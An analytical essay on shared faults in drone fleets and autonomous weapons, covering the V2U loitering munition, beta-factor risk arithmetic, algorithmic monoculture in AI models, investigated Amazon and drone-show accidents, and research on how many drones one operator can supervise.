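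One aircraft can also pass an error to the others. The V2U is the best available example, though the evidence is thin. According to The Straits Times, each V2U in a group has wings of a different colour, and the colours set the order of attack. A red drone might take the highest-priority target and an orange one the second-highest. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red one's target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move ahead of its turn, and the drones behind it may follow. Losing sight of a single drone, perhaps because of glare or smoke, could send several drones to the wrong targets.

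Most of what outsiders know about V2U groups comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone-warfare specialist. In May 2025 he reported that seven V2Us had formed a circle over the village of Velykyi Burluk before diving at vehicles and people near a market. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) relays his account that the drones recognised one another by the colours on their wings, but adds that Ukrainian military intelligence did not address whether they work as a swarm. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* mentions coloured markings on only one of the seven. None of these accounts describes a drone attacking before its turn, so this is a plausible design weakness rather than a known accident.

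The V2U navigates with a pre-loaded map and looks for objects that match pre-loaded images of valuable Ukrainian equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*. If one of those images also resembled a common farm vehicle, every drone with that image set could mistake the vehicle for a target, even if the drones exchanged no information.

Aircraft in civil fleets can also share information about their surroundings. At a Wing nest, one hovering aircraft updates the reference map. If the others use that map, a dirty lens on the first aircraft could leave them all with an inaccurate map of the ground.

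### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to put numbers on common causes is the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failure rate $\lambda$ into two parts, as ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains:

$$\lambda_{\text{common}} = \beta\lambda \qquad \lambda_{\text{independent}} = (1-\beta)\lambda$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of failures that come from the common cause. The model assumes that this cause makes the whole group fail, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* notes. So if $\beta$ is 1, the components only fail together, and if it is 0, each fails on its own.

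Take the 20 delivery drones and suppose that each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. That is far too high for a real service, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing five or more drones in a day is

$$P(X \ge 5) = \sum_{k=5}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.01^k \, 0.99^{20-k} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-6}$$

or about 1.4 in a million. If one shared fault causes all the failures, the chance of losing all 20 is 1%. The expected loss is 0.2 aircraft a day in both cases.

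| $\beta$ | Expected loss per day | Chance of losing five or more | Chance of losing all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.4 in a million | practically zero |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Even when shared faults cause only a small share of failures, they account for most of the risk of losing many drones in one day. If one failure in a hundred comes from a shared fault, losing five or more drones in a day is about 70 times more likely than if all failures were independent. These fleets have the same average accident rate, so a regulator who looked only at that rate would see no difference between them.

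A short safety record can be misleading. Over 100 days, the fleet with independent failures has about a two-in-a-billion chance of losing no drones, while the fleet whose drones only fail together has a 37% chance. Someone comparing the two records at that point might well conclude that the second fleet was safer.

$\beta$ is hard to estimate for a new kind of fleet. Engineers in other industries often derive it from a checklist about design and operating practice, which relies on generic assumptions. The model's assumption that everything fails together is also too strong for many drone faults, since rain over half a city affects only the drones flying there. More detailed models estimate how often a failure involves exactly two components, exactly three, and so on, but they need data on many failures of several components at once, which drone fleets probably don't have yet.

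### Flights exposed before a stop

The beta-factor model treats a common failure as if it happened all at once. In a delivery fleet, the fault usually meets one flight after another, so the damage depends on how quickly someone stops the launches:

$$\text{flights exposed} = \text{launch rate} \times (t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

The three times are how long people take to notice the fault, how long they take to decide what to do, and how long the stop takes to come into effect.

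The example fleet launches about 1.5 flights a minute when all 20 drones are in the air and a round trip takes a little over 13 minutes. Suppose the operator needs 10 minutes to notice a fault and 4 to decide that it affects the whole fleet, and stopping the fleet takes another 2. The fleet launches 24 more flights in those 16 minutes. If the fault came from outside, such as a false navigation signal, the drones already in the air are exposed too.

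The launch rate matters as much as the delay. If Wing's proposed Atlanta service spread its maximum of 17,200 deliveries evenly over a 12-hour day, it would launch about 24 flights a minute. The same 16 minutes would then expose about 380 flights to the fault. An operator who watches only one nest would see a few of them.

A fault is likely to take longest to notice when it is rare. Suppose it affects one flight in 100. The operator reasonably treats the first bad flight as a random error and stops launches only after the second. On average, the second bad flight is the 200th launch, which the example fleet reaches after more than two hours. A faster stop button would save only a few flights here. Automatically comparing flights for signs of the same error could save many more, provided the comparison used data the fault hadn't corrupted.

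### Scharre's argument about autonomous weapons

Scharre, a defence analyst at the US think tank Center for a New American Security, made a similar argument about weapons in 2016. He used the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. Damage potential depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. For weapons, it also depends on the speed of attacks, the amount of ammunition and the area within reach.

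To isolate the effect of autonomy, he compared weapons that could use the same sensor and targeting software to attack enemy radars. A person fires the HARM missile at a particular radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy drone circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, looking for radars to dive into. If the software mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one, the HARM can attack it only if it lies within the missile's narrow view during the short flight. The Harpy has over 30 times as long to find one. The operator can stop launching Harpies but may be unable to recall those already in the air, which could keep making the same mistake until their flights end.

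Scharre then imagined a reusable drone that attacks radars. If a person has to approve each strike, they have a reason to refuse the next one after a bad strike. A fully autonomous version could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. Every other drone of the same type would probably have the same flaw, so Scharre argued that armed forces should consider the damage they could all do together. He thought such a shared flaw could lead to mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

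He accepted that autonomous weapons might fail less often than people. But he argued that people make different mistakes from one another, so thousands of soldiers would be extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake.

That comparison makes people look somewhat better than they are. Soldiers share maps, training and intelligence, and a wrong entry on a target list can mislead all of them. Operators who approve strikes from the same misleading display may also make the same mistake. Scharre's fail-safe therefore works only if the operator has enough information to judge, and he says as much in a footnote that excludes "merely pro forma approval". Still, people can notice things that the software's designers left out, as the human commanders in the Swarm Forge trial did when several drones proposed attacking white pickups.

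Scharre also doubted that testing could remove the risk. He cited estimates that ordinary software has 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines and that very rigorous testing can reduce this to 0.1 to 0.5. At the lowest rate, the F-35 fighter's more than 20 million lines of code would still contain about 2,000 errors. Most of these would presumably be harmless, and the estimates are a rough guide at best because they come from a 2004 book. Whatever the true error rate, nobody can test every combination of software state and surroundings.

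### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers who study hiring and lending have a similar worry about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The obvious danger is that they all fail together when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

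In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each can use its own ranking of the candidates or buy a more accurate one that is available to both. If both buy it, the second firm gets the runner-up on a list whose errors have already affected the first choice, whereas a fresh ranking would give it an independent view of the remaining candidates. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by buying the shared ranking, whatever the other does, yet both would do better on average if neither bought it. The problem disappears if the shared ranking is accurate enough.

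Most of this doesn't apply to delivery drones, which don't compete for customers from a ranked list. Attack drones that work down a shared list of targets are closer to the model. If the list wrongly puts a bus second, the second drone will attack the bus, but a drone that ranked the remaining targets independently might not. Even in hiring, the harm may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a related model and concluded that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

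Later researchers have tested how far current AI models share errors. Copies of the same model share a great many. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one language model had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula for the effective number of independent judges is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

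where $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors, about 0.68 in this case. With the same correlation, 20 copies would still be worth only about 1.4 judges, so enlarging a fleet of identical drones adds almost nothing to its collective judgment.

Buying from different suppliers may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *ClinEdge* (2026) found a similar pattern in seven leading systems on difficult medical cases. Their verdicts agreed 74.4% of the time, compared with 66.8% expected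 if their failures had been independent.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, challenge this way of measuring it. Two models may fail together because some questions are hard. For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time should agree on 68% of questions if they are independent. But suppose both always get the easy half right and each gets 60% of the hard half right. They then agree on 76% of the questions, even though neither influences the other. The difference is about as large as the one in *ClinEdge*. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for difficulty in data that Kim and colleagues had used, much of the apparent monoculture vanished, and some correlations turned slightly negative. But they also found that the adjustment can hide real monoculture, because if all the models are alike, the questions they fail because of shared weaknesses look like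 hard questions.

Twenty drones that all misread fine rain will fail together, whether their models are too similar or the scene is hard for every vision model. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. If the models share errors because they have similar designs or training, a different model could catch some of them. If the scene is hard for any camera-based model, a second supplier won't help much, and the fleet needs another kind of evidence, such as weather radar. An organisation can test whether a second model would help before buying it. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) offers a measure based on the share of objects that every detector gets wrong in the same image.

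### One correction for the whole fleet

The best counterargument is that shared software also lets one correction reach every aircraft. Twenty pilots with different bad habits need retraining one by one, and some will slip back. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) similarly argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm than when they result from many algorithms interacting. They conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so he had already considered the risk.

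The reply is stronger than the beta-factor example suggests. In that example, independent failures destroy 0.2 drones a day, or 73 a year if nobody can remove their causes and the company replaces each lost drone. A shared fault that engineers remove for good after it strikes once destroys at most the 20 drones in the fleet, so it causes far fewer total losses.

This depends on the correction working. If each correction introduced a new fault as bad as the old one, the expected loss would return to 73 a year. Sheh and colleagues explain why this is a concern for machine-learning systems. If a vehicle fails to detect certain objects, its developers can train it on those objects, but they may not know why it missed them, what else it misses, or whether the new training has caused errors elsewhere. The same problem arose in the satellite catalogue case, even without machine learning, when the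 first correction introduced a different misreading of the same vocabulary and none of the three checks detected it.

Operators also have to decide whether to keep the fleet flying while engineers correct the fault. Sheh and colleagues observe that society can take away a dangerous driver's licence without stopping anyone else from driving, whereas a fleet with a single AI "driver" would have to stop altogether. They say that grounding a whole fleet is not a viable way to control risk. That seems too sweeping for parcel delivery, where a halt mostly means late parcels, but grounding would be a serious problem for a police force that relies on its drones in emergencies.

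A correction also can't undo the errors that led to it. In Amazon's accidents in Oregon and Arizona, several drones made the same error, but the company could replace the aircraft. With armed drones, the first round of errors may kill people, and it may be over before anyone notices a pattern. The case for shared software is therefore much stronger when the first few errors do little harm, which is also why engineers favour staged release and, less often, deliberately different software versions.

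## Accidents in which several drones made the same error

Several drones from one fleet have failed together in at least four civil accidents since 2023. One pair of crashes followed a software change, and another involved a crane that went up after the morning's safety check. The other two accidents happened at drone shows, one with incorrectly entered settings and one where the drones launched into strong wind. The timing of each accident is known well enough to examine what a person could have noticed and what they could still have done about it.

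### Oregon, December 2024

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing its MK30 delivery drones in light rain at its range in rural Oregon. Shortly before 10 am, one dropped its package at a dummy house and flew back to its landing pad. At 217 feet, it cut the power to its six propellers and fell to the ground. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same from 183 feet. These details come from The Star's *Amazon removed backup landing sensors before drone crashes*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report on documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator.

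The MK30 has lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. DroneDJ (2025) reported that a software change had made the lidar more sensitive, so that in rain it falsely indicated that the drones were on the ground. The software then stopped the propellers, as it should after a landing, and the drones fell. This is much like the hypothetical rain fault, except that the drones in that example flew too fast.

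Without air resistance, the time an object takes to fall from height $h$ is

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

which gives about 3.7 seconds from 217 feet and 3.4 seconds from 183 feet. Nobody could notice the stopped motors, work out what had happened and restart them in that time. A person could therefore have prevented only the second crash, by doing something in the four minutes after the first.

Whether that was possible depends on where the second drone was. If it was still on the ground, someone only had to keep it there, and at a test range an unexplained crash is reason enough to do that. If it was already flying, it was running the same software in the same rain and had to land somewhere, so calling it back to the pad might have led to the same shutdown. An engineer who suspected the lidar could have tried to get the drone out of the rain before landing it, but four minutes is not much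 time to work out that the lidar might be at fault.

Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* explains that earlier Amazon drones could also detect a landing with "squat switches", metal prongs that confirm contact with the ground. Amazon left these off the MK30. Futurism's *Droning On* reports that Bloomberg's sources thought the switches would probably have prevented the shutdowns. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. A spokesperson also said the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, according to Slashdot.

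Rain could not have pressed the switches at 217 feet, so they would have provided evidence that didn't share the lidar's fault. Whatever Amazon had replaced them with did not stop either shutdown. Amazon still has a point, because a switch helps only if the software waits for its signal before cutting the motors, and switches can fail too. The company has since added "multiple sensor inputs" to keep false readings from causing crashes, which suggests that the software had relied too heavily on the lidar. Amazon paused its drone flights soon after the crashes to change the software, though it said the crashes were not the "primary reason" for the pause, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025).

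### Tolleson, October 2025

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s making commercial deliveries from Amazon's site in Tolleson, near Phoenix, hit the same crane nine minutes apart. It was a calm, clear morning. The NTSB's factual reports on the first drone and the second drone, which the independent archive NTSB Reports reproduces, give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a worksite about 1.25 miles from the delivery centre |
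| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew does its morning rooftop scan and finds no obstructions that would interrupt flights |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone departs |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop, about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58:04 | It starts to drop from about 200 feet |
| 09:58:08 | Contact ends, about 160 feet east of the crane |

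Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the area for obstructions in the morning and again around midday, so a crane that went up at 8 am could stand for about four hours before the next scan. The crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet, and the drones' planned altitude was about 200 feet. The operator also estimated that the drones hit the crane at 150 to 165 feet, which doesn't fit well with the heights the drones recorded.

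The out-of-date information came from a human procedure, not a software fault. The error was still systematic, because any drone flying the same route at the same height that morning could have hit the crane. Better route-planning software would not have helped if it had received the same scan result.

The MK30 also has what Amazon calls a "sophisticated on-board detect and avoid system" (Skores, 2025, *Amazon resumes drone delivery after two of its aircraft crashed into crane*), but it didn't prevent either collision. Amazon resumed deliveries two days after the accident, saying it was confident there was no problem with the drones or their supporting technology. It also introduced more visual inspections for cranes. The company's statement could be accurate if the onboard system was not designed to detect a crane boom at cruising height, but in that case safety depended more on the twice-daily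 scan than customers might have assumed. The NTSB's factual reports do not give a probable cause, identify who was supervising the flights or describe any alerts that person received.

The most important interval is the 7 minutes and 22 seconds between the end of the first drone's data and the second drone's departure. A supervisor who saw the data stop could not have known from that alone whether the drone had crashed or only lost its link. Either possibility would have justified holding the next flight on that route until someone had found the first drone, even if the supervisor did not know about the crane.

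The crane operator felt the first impact at 09:49, stopped work and was still assessing the strike when the second drone arrived. They could perhaps have lowered the boom, but they had no reason to expect another drone. They also couldn't ground the fleet, and Amazon, which could, may not have known about the collision. In November 2026, a customer near Detroit watched a single MK30 take off beneath a fibre-optic cable and realised it was going to hit the cable, but he had no way to stop it either. CNN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood* describes how the drone lost a propeller and came down on his neighbour's garage.

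The damage in Tolleson could have been worse on a busier morning. The FAA's *Final Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2024) considered up to 469 delivery flights a day from the site. If Amazon spread them evenly over 12 hours, nearly five would leave in the time between the first loss and the second departure, though probably not all on the same route.

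### Orlando, December 2024

In a drone show, hundreds of small drones fly pre-programmed paths while a pilot supervises them from a ground computer. Sky Elements launched a show with 500 drones at Lake Eola in Orlando on 21 December 2024. Some of the drones collided soon after takeoff, the pilot lost control of 43, and one hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery.

According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones were not accepting the launch data during preparations, and the crew got all 500 onto the network only about five minutes before the show. They then rebooted the whole fleet and removed two drones that still had problems. Everything else showed green, but the file containing the final flight paths had not reached the drones. At takeoff, the drones rose in uneven layers instead of uniform ones.

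The NTSB's final report, published in September 2026, gave an earlier setup error as the probable cause. The pilot had failed to centre the show over the drones' starting positions. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) reported that the centre was about 5 metres off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several crossed paths as they climbed. When someone later adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change.

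The pilot had also entered the show's heading incorrectly, by about 7 degrees. At 150 metres from the point of rotation, that error moves a drone sideways by about 18 metres, which is how much closer to the spectators the investigators found the show had moved. The geofence made this slightly worse. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had reduced its buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the pilot's laptop still had the 5-metre setting, which apparently allowed the drones to get closer to the audience before they crossed the boundary.

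Because the plan itself was misplaced, each drone could follow its instructions accurately and still be in the wrong place. The pilot's screen might also have looked normal if it compared the drones only with that plan. The clearest evidence of the error was the physical positions of the launch grid and the audience.

Once the drones were in the air, the pilot had very little time. The one that hit the boy flew for less than a minute, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). It climbed to about 138 feet, hovered briefly and then came down, reaching 66 mph before it crossed the geofence. The pilot told investigators that letting the show continue was safer than pausing it, given the steps involved and the other drones' flight paths. The remaining drones finished the show and landed without further trouble, which gives his judgment some support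 but doesn't show that pausing would have been worse. The decision probably came too late to help the boy.

The pilot had much more power before takeoff, when he could have delayed the show. He had worked on about 300 shows, and later told investigators that delaying another five to ten minutes and going through his checklist once more might have changed the outcome.

Three months later, an accident in Durham, England, involved a random error in one drone from a similar fleet. The drone, one of 540 in a show, climbed to 196 metres and left its geofence. Its motors cut out automatically, and it landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the edge of the safety area. According to the AAIB, the UK's air accident investigator, the companies involved agreed that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had caused false position and altitude estimates. A pilot in that situation has one drone to worry about,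 whereas the Orlando pilot had to consider whether stopping the faulty show would cause more collisions.

### Melbourne, July 2023

The best evidence about what a pilot saw comes from a drone show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne on 14 July 2023, because the ground computer recorded its screen and the crew's conversation. Of the 500 drones, 427 ended up in the water. They all had the same published wind limit of 8 metres per second, and the wind in the show area was more than twice that. *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, the final report from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), reconstructs the flight in unusual detail.

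The pilot gave the launch command at 18:30:15. About 20 seconds after the launch, a display in the top corner of the screen showed a wind of 9.9 metres per second, and 85 drones were reporting errors. At 18:31:11, the drones automatically began moving out over the harbour. At 18:31:43, the pilot tried to make them hold position but had not selected any drones to receive the command. A second attempt five seconds later reached every drone that was still connected. Between 18:32:30 and 18:32:50, the computer lost contact with almost 400 of them.

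The pilot therefore had roughly half a minute between the first clear wind warning on the screen and the drones' move over the water. The drones were still above the launch site, so a command to land would probably have saved many of them, though some were already out of position. The pilot told investigators that they would likely have ended the show if they had seen the reading, but neither the pilot nor the copilot knew the wind display existed. The display came with a new version of the ground software, on which the pilots had no formal training, and it did not raise an alert when the wind exceeded the limit.

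The pilot noticed the errors, but the software presented them one drone at a time. It gave a "T" code to any drone more than 0.8 metres from its planned position, and the pilot only had to monitor that drone unless it kept drifting. This is sensible for one drone, but at the worst point 397 drones had the code at once, which was strong evidence of a common cause. The software had pop-up warnings for some problems affecting several drones, such as a command that failed to arrive, but none for most of the fleet being out of position.

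The command to hold position didn't help because the motors were too weak for that wind. Most of the drones sank towards the water while the computer still showed them as holding. Recalling all 500 would probably have caused more collisions, since the drones had no sensors for avoiding one another. Once they were over the harbour, the pilot had no good way to save the whole fleet.

The same pilot had cut back a test the night before because the wind was above the limit, so they were willing to act on a wind reading when they had one. On the evening of the show, they measured 7 metres per second on the ground 13 minutes before launch and knew that the wind was likely to be stronger higher up. The company's wind plan allowed them to send up one drone to check, but the pilot didn't know this. The investigators thought it highly likely that this drone would have met similar conditions and made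 it clear that the show should not proceed.

They were also short of time. Moving the show to avoid a boat's mast took up 18 of the last 30 minutes, and the harbour was closed to boats for only 15 minutes. The company's new chief executive had come to watch. The company had never cancelled a show because of wind, and the pilot had flown more than 30 without an incident. That experience may have made another launch feel safe, but it was weak evidence about flying above the wind limit.

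### How much time each person had

Reacting to the first loss in a delivery fleet can protect later flights. In Oregon and Tolleson, no drones were lost after the second, so a supervisor who waited for a second failure before suspecting a shared fault would not have prevented any losses. Waiting is reasonable if failures are frequent and do little harm, but when an 80-pound drone disappears over a town without explanation, it seems better to stop flights after the first loss.

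Halting a whole fleet after every failure would sometimes mean stopping for a random fault, such as a worn motor or a broken radio link. That could be expensive for Amazon, which delivers nearly 6,000 packages a day. In Tolleson, a hold on one route would have been enough. In Oregon, the common factors were the software and the rain, so a useful hold would have covered every drone with that software in wet weather.

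In a drone show, one launch decision exposes the whole fleet, so the exposure formula includes no later launches for the supervisor to prevent. Noticing a fault a few seconds earlier can still help, as it might have in Melbourne, but checking before takeoff helps much more. Sky Elements now requires signed checklists, locked flight settings and independent verification of the show's parameters. The Melbourne company introduced wind tests with individual drones and several points at which the crew can call off a launch.

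Both companies also require two qualified pilots at every show. This will help if the second pilot checks the evidence separately, but the Melbourne show already had a copilot. The copilot, who was also the company's chief remote pilot, told the pilot more than once that the conditions were suitable. A second person with the same incomplete information and more authority can make it harder for the pilot to refuse a launch.

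A safe place to drop the drones would also help. FLYING's *Questions Remain After July Fourth Drone Show Falls Apart* describes a US company's plan to send its drones into a lake if a flight had to end. A pilot with that option can stop a show without first working out how to bring every drone home, provided the drones are over empty water when the trouble starts.

### What the accident record leaves out

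These accidents show that a shared fault can bring down several drones in a real fleet, and that the causes include settings and survey procedures as well as software. They don't show how often this happens or how often people prevent it. If an operator notices a bad update and grounds the fleet before anything crashes, investigators may have nothing to examine.

The reporting rules leave out some crashes too. WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable* cites the FAA as saying that operators must report an incident if someone is seriously hurt or if damage to anything other than the drone exceeds $500. Under that rule alone, a company could lose ten drones over empty fields without having to report the crashes. Investigators also choose which cases to pursue. FLYING reported that the NTSB was reviewing the Tolleson collisions but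 would not investigate an MK30 incident in Waco, Texas.

Some kinds of accident probably get more publicity than others. The Orlando drones fell in front of an audience, and a television helicopter filmed the wreckage in Tolleson. A shared fault that sends 50 parcels to the wrong gardens, or makes a police fleet miss people on the ground, would be harder to recognise as one event.

For these reasons, we can't judge from the accident record how good human supervisors are. Suppose one industry has 100 shared faults in a year and its operators catch 90 of them before a crash. Another has 10 shared faults, and its operators catch none. Both have 10 accidents, and someone who read only the accident reports would see operators fail every time in both industries. To tell the two apart, we would need records of the faults that operators caught, including fleet halts that turned out to be unnecessary.

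The cases are also all civilian, and only one caused any injuries. The US Patriot missile system's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 are better evidence of how people supervise weapons.

Having so few accidents to study also makes it hard to tell whether one correction for the whole fleet will work. In December 2025, for example, Waymo began a recall to update the software in 3,067 driverless cars, after US regulators opened an inquiry into incidents involving school buses in Austin. The NTSB was still investigating two more incidents there from January 2026 and had not determined their cause. The update may have fixed one fault and left another, or it may not have fixed the original fault.

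## How many aircraft one person can supervise

US regulators have let a single Wing operator run 2 drones in some operations and up to 100 in others. Experiments have produced a similar range of estimates, from one or two aircraft to more than a hundred. Much of the variation comes from differences in the tasks researchers gave operators. Almost none of the estimates account for many drones needing help at once, which a shared fault can cause.

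### Fan-out

The usual calculation, which researchers first applied to ground robots, starts with two times. Neglect time ($NT$) is how long an operator can leave a drone alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time ($IT$) is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up to that level. Fan-out is the number of drones that one person can handle:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

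The fraction is the number of other drones the operator can attend to while the first one flies on its own, and the 1 is for the first drone.

Suppose each of the 20 delivery drones needs 15 seconds of attention in every 10 minutes. Each drone's neglect time is 585 seconds, so fan-out is 585/15 + 1 = 40. With 20 drones, the operator is busy for 300 seconds out of every 600, or half the time.

An operator with 40 drones would have no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, an operator reaches 70% with 28 drones. If each drone calls at random, some calls will also come while the operator is dealing with another drone. By a rough estimate, a drone in the fleet of 20 would wait six or seven seconds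 on average, which is probably harmless for most requests.

### Time spent waiting

Fan-out describes an ideal operator who notices every problem immediately. Cummings and Mitchell added the time that a drone spends waiting for a real one ($WT$):

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

A drone may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another drone, or it may wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. After noticing, the operator has to remember what the drone was doing and work out what has gone wrong. Cummings and Mitchell count that time as part of interaction time. They couldn't measure it separately, because mouse clicks show which drone a person has selected but not when the person has understood its situation.

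If a drone in the example waits 30 seconds on average before the operator starts to deal with it, fan-out falls from 40 to 585/45 + 1 = 14. The same fleet of 20 would then be too large.

Cummings and Mitchell measured real waiting times by asking 12 people to each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Most were officers or officer cadets, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in service. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. The four versions of the software ranged from a plain table of times to management by exception, in which the software armed and fired weapons unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

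Drones waited far longer because people failed to notice problems (264 seconds on average) than because people were busy with other drones (35 seconds). Including this waiting time cut estimates of how many drones one person can supervise, known as fan-out, by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The cut was smallest with management by exception, which should have left people with the least to do.

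One version of the software highlighted busy periods in the schedule and suggested ways to avoid them. People who used it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed immediate help. Software that helps with planning can evidently make supervision worse.

These results come from only three people per version, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. The researchers also recorded a problem as unnoticed whenever the person was taking no action of any kind, though some of those people may have been thinking. The formula uses waiting time to calculate how many drones one person can supervise, but waiting time depends partly on the number of drones, so a figure measured with 4 drones is probably too low for 20. Cummings and Mitchell presented the result only as an upper limit.

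### Simulator studies with up to 17 aircraft

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared nine simulator results and found that the maximum number of aircraft one person could supervise ranged from 1 to 12. The maximum was four or five when software flew the aircraft and helped with navigation but needed a person to approve its proposals. It rose to between 8 and 12 when software did more of the navigation or acted unless someone objected.

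The highest figure, 12, came from a study of Tomahawk cruise missiles, which don't have to return or land and whose short flights leave little time to change the plan. The operator made only high-level decisions, such as where each missile should go. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues classify these operators as still approving the software's proposals, so management by consent doesn't in itself limit people to five vehicles. The limit depends on how often the software needs their approval. The figure of 11 came from air traffic controllers, whose aircraft presumably had pilots aboard to deal with most problems.

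In most of these studies, experts watched the sessions and decided whether the operator was coping. This is reasonable for a single experiment, but experts watching different tasks may have different standards. A separate model in the same paper put a cost on fuel, missed targets and delays. It predicted the best results with two to four combat drones and much worse results with more than about five. An operator may therefore be able to control five drones but get more done with three.

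*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) provides better evidence of how much the task matters, because it reports tests of experienced military operators on different jobs in the same laboratory. Five operators first checked the health of simulated drones. With a paper checklist, they took five minutes to check one drone and found five drones exhausting. With software that marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault, they detected most faults in about five seconds. With a single status icon for each drone, they could supervise 15 to 17 drones.

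But detecting a fault was much easier than finding its source, which took operators an average of 13 minutes. When Porat and colleagues added graphs of how each reading had changed, operators found the source in under five minutes in 95% of cases. With the graphs, they managed only about 10 drones because they spent more time investigating. This seems to me the most useful comparison in these studies for a connected fleet, since an operator has to know something about a fault's cause to judge whether other drones share it.

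The limit was far lower when operators also had to use the cameras. Porat and colleagues asked ten operators to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline with three drones. Each scenario lasted four minutes and contained eight events, none of them simultaneous. Only three operators completed the scenarios with any success, and the other seven gave up early.

### Safe separation and wasted time

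A NASA experiment shows that the number of aircraft one person can supervise can depend on the measure used. Monk, Rorie and colleagues, in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, tested 15 active-duty drone pilots with one, three and five simulated Reapers, which are large military drones. In each 40-minute session, pilots sent the aircraft to circle assigned places for four or five minutes, carried out two urgent camera tasks, and avoided six scripted conflicts with other traffic. The detect-and-avoid system warned them of each conflict and showed which headings and altitudes were safe.

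| Average result per session | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in which the aircraft came too close | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 seconds | 60 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Extra time circling after a task was finished | 16 seconds | 76 seconds | 214 seconds |
| Tasks completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Tasks completed per aircraft | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

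(The first row gives totals for all sessions.)

Pilots kept five aircraft separated from other traffic almost as well as one, and only one of the three failures resulted from a pilot responding too late. But with five aircraft, pilots left each one circling for more than three minutes after it had finished its task, and they said that three aircraft were about the most they could comfortably manage. This delay might be unacceptable to a team searching for a missing swimmer, but a delivery company might accept it because five aircraft still completed more tasks in total.

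The pilots responded quickly to conflicts, which set off an alarm, but they were slow to act when a conflict was over or an aircraft had circled for long enough, which they had to remember to check without an alarm. Supervisors of connected fleets may be slow to notice shared faults for the same reason, since the shared faults in the Tolleson and Orlando accidents don't seem to have set off a clear alarm in time.

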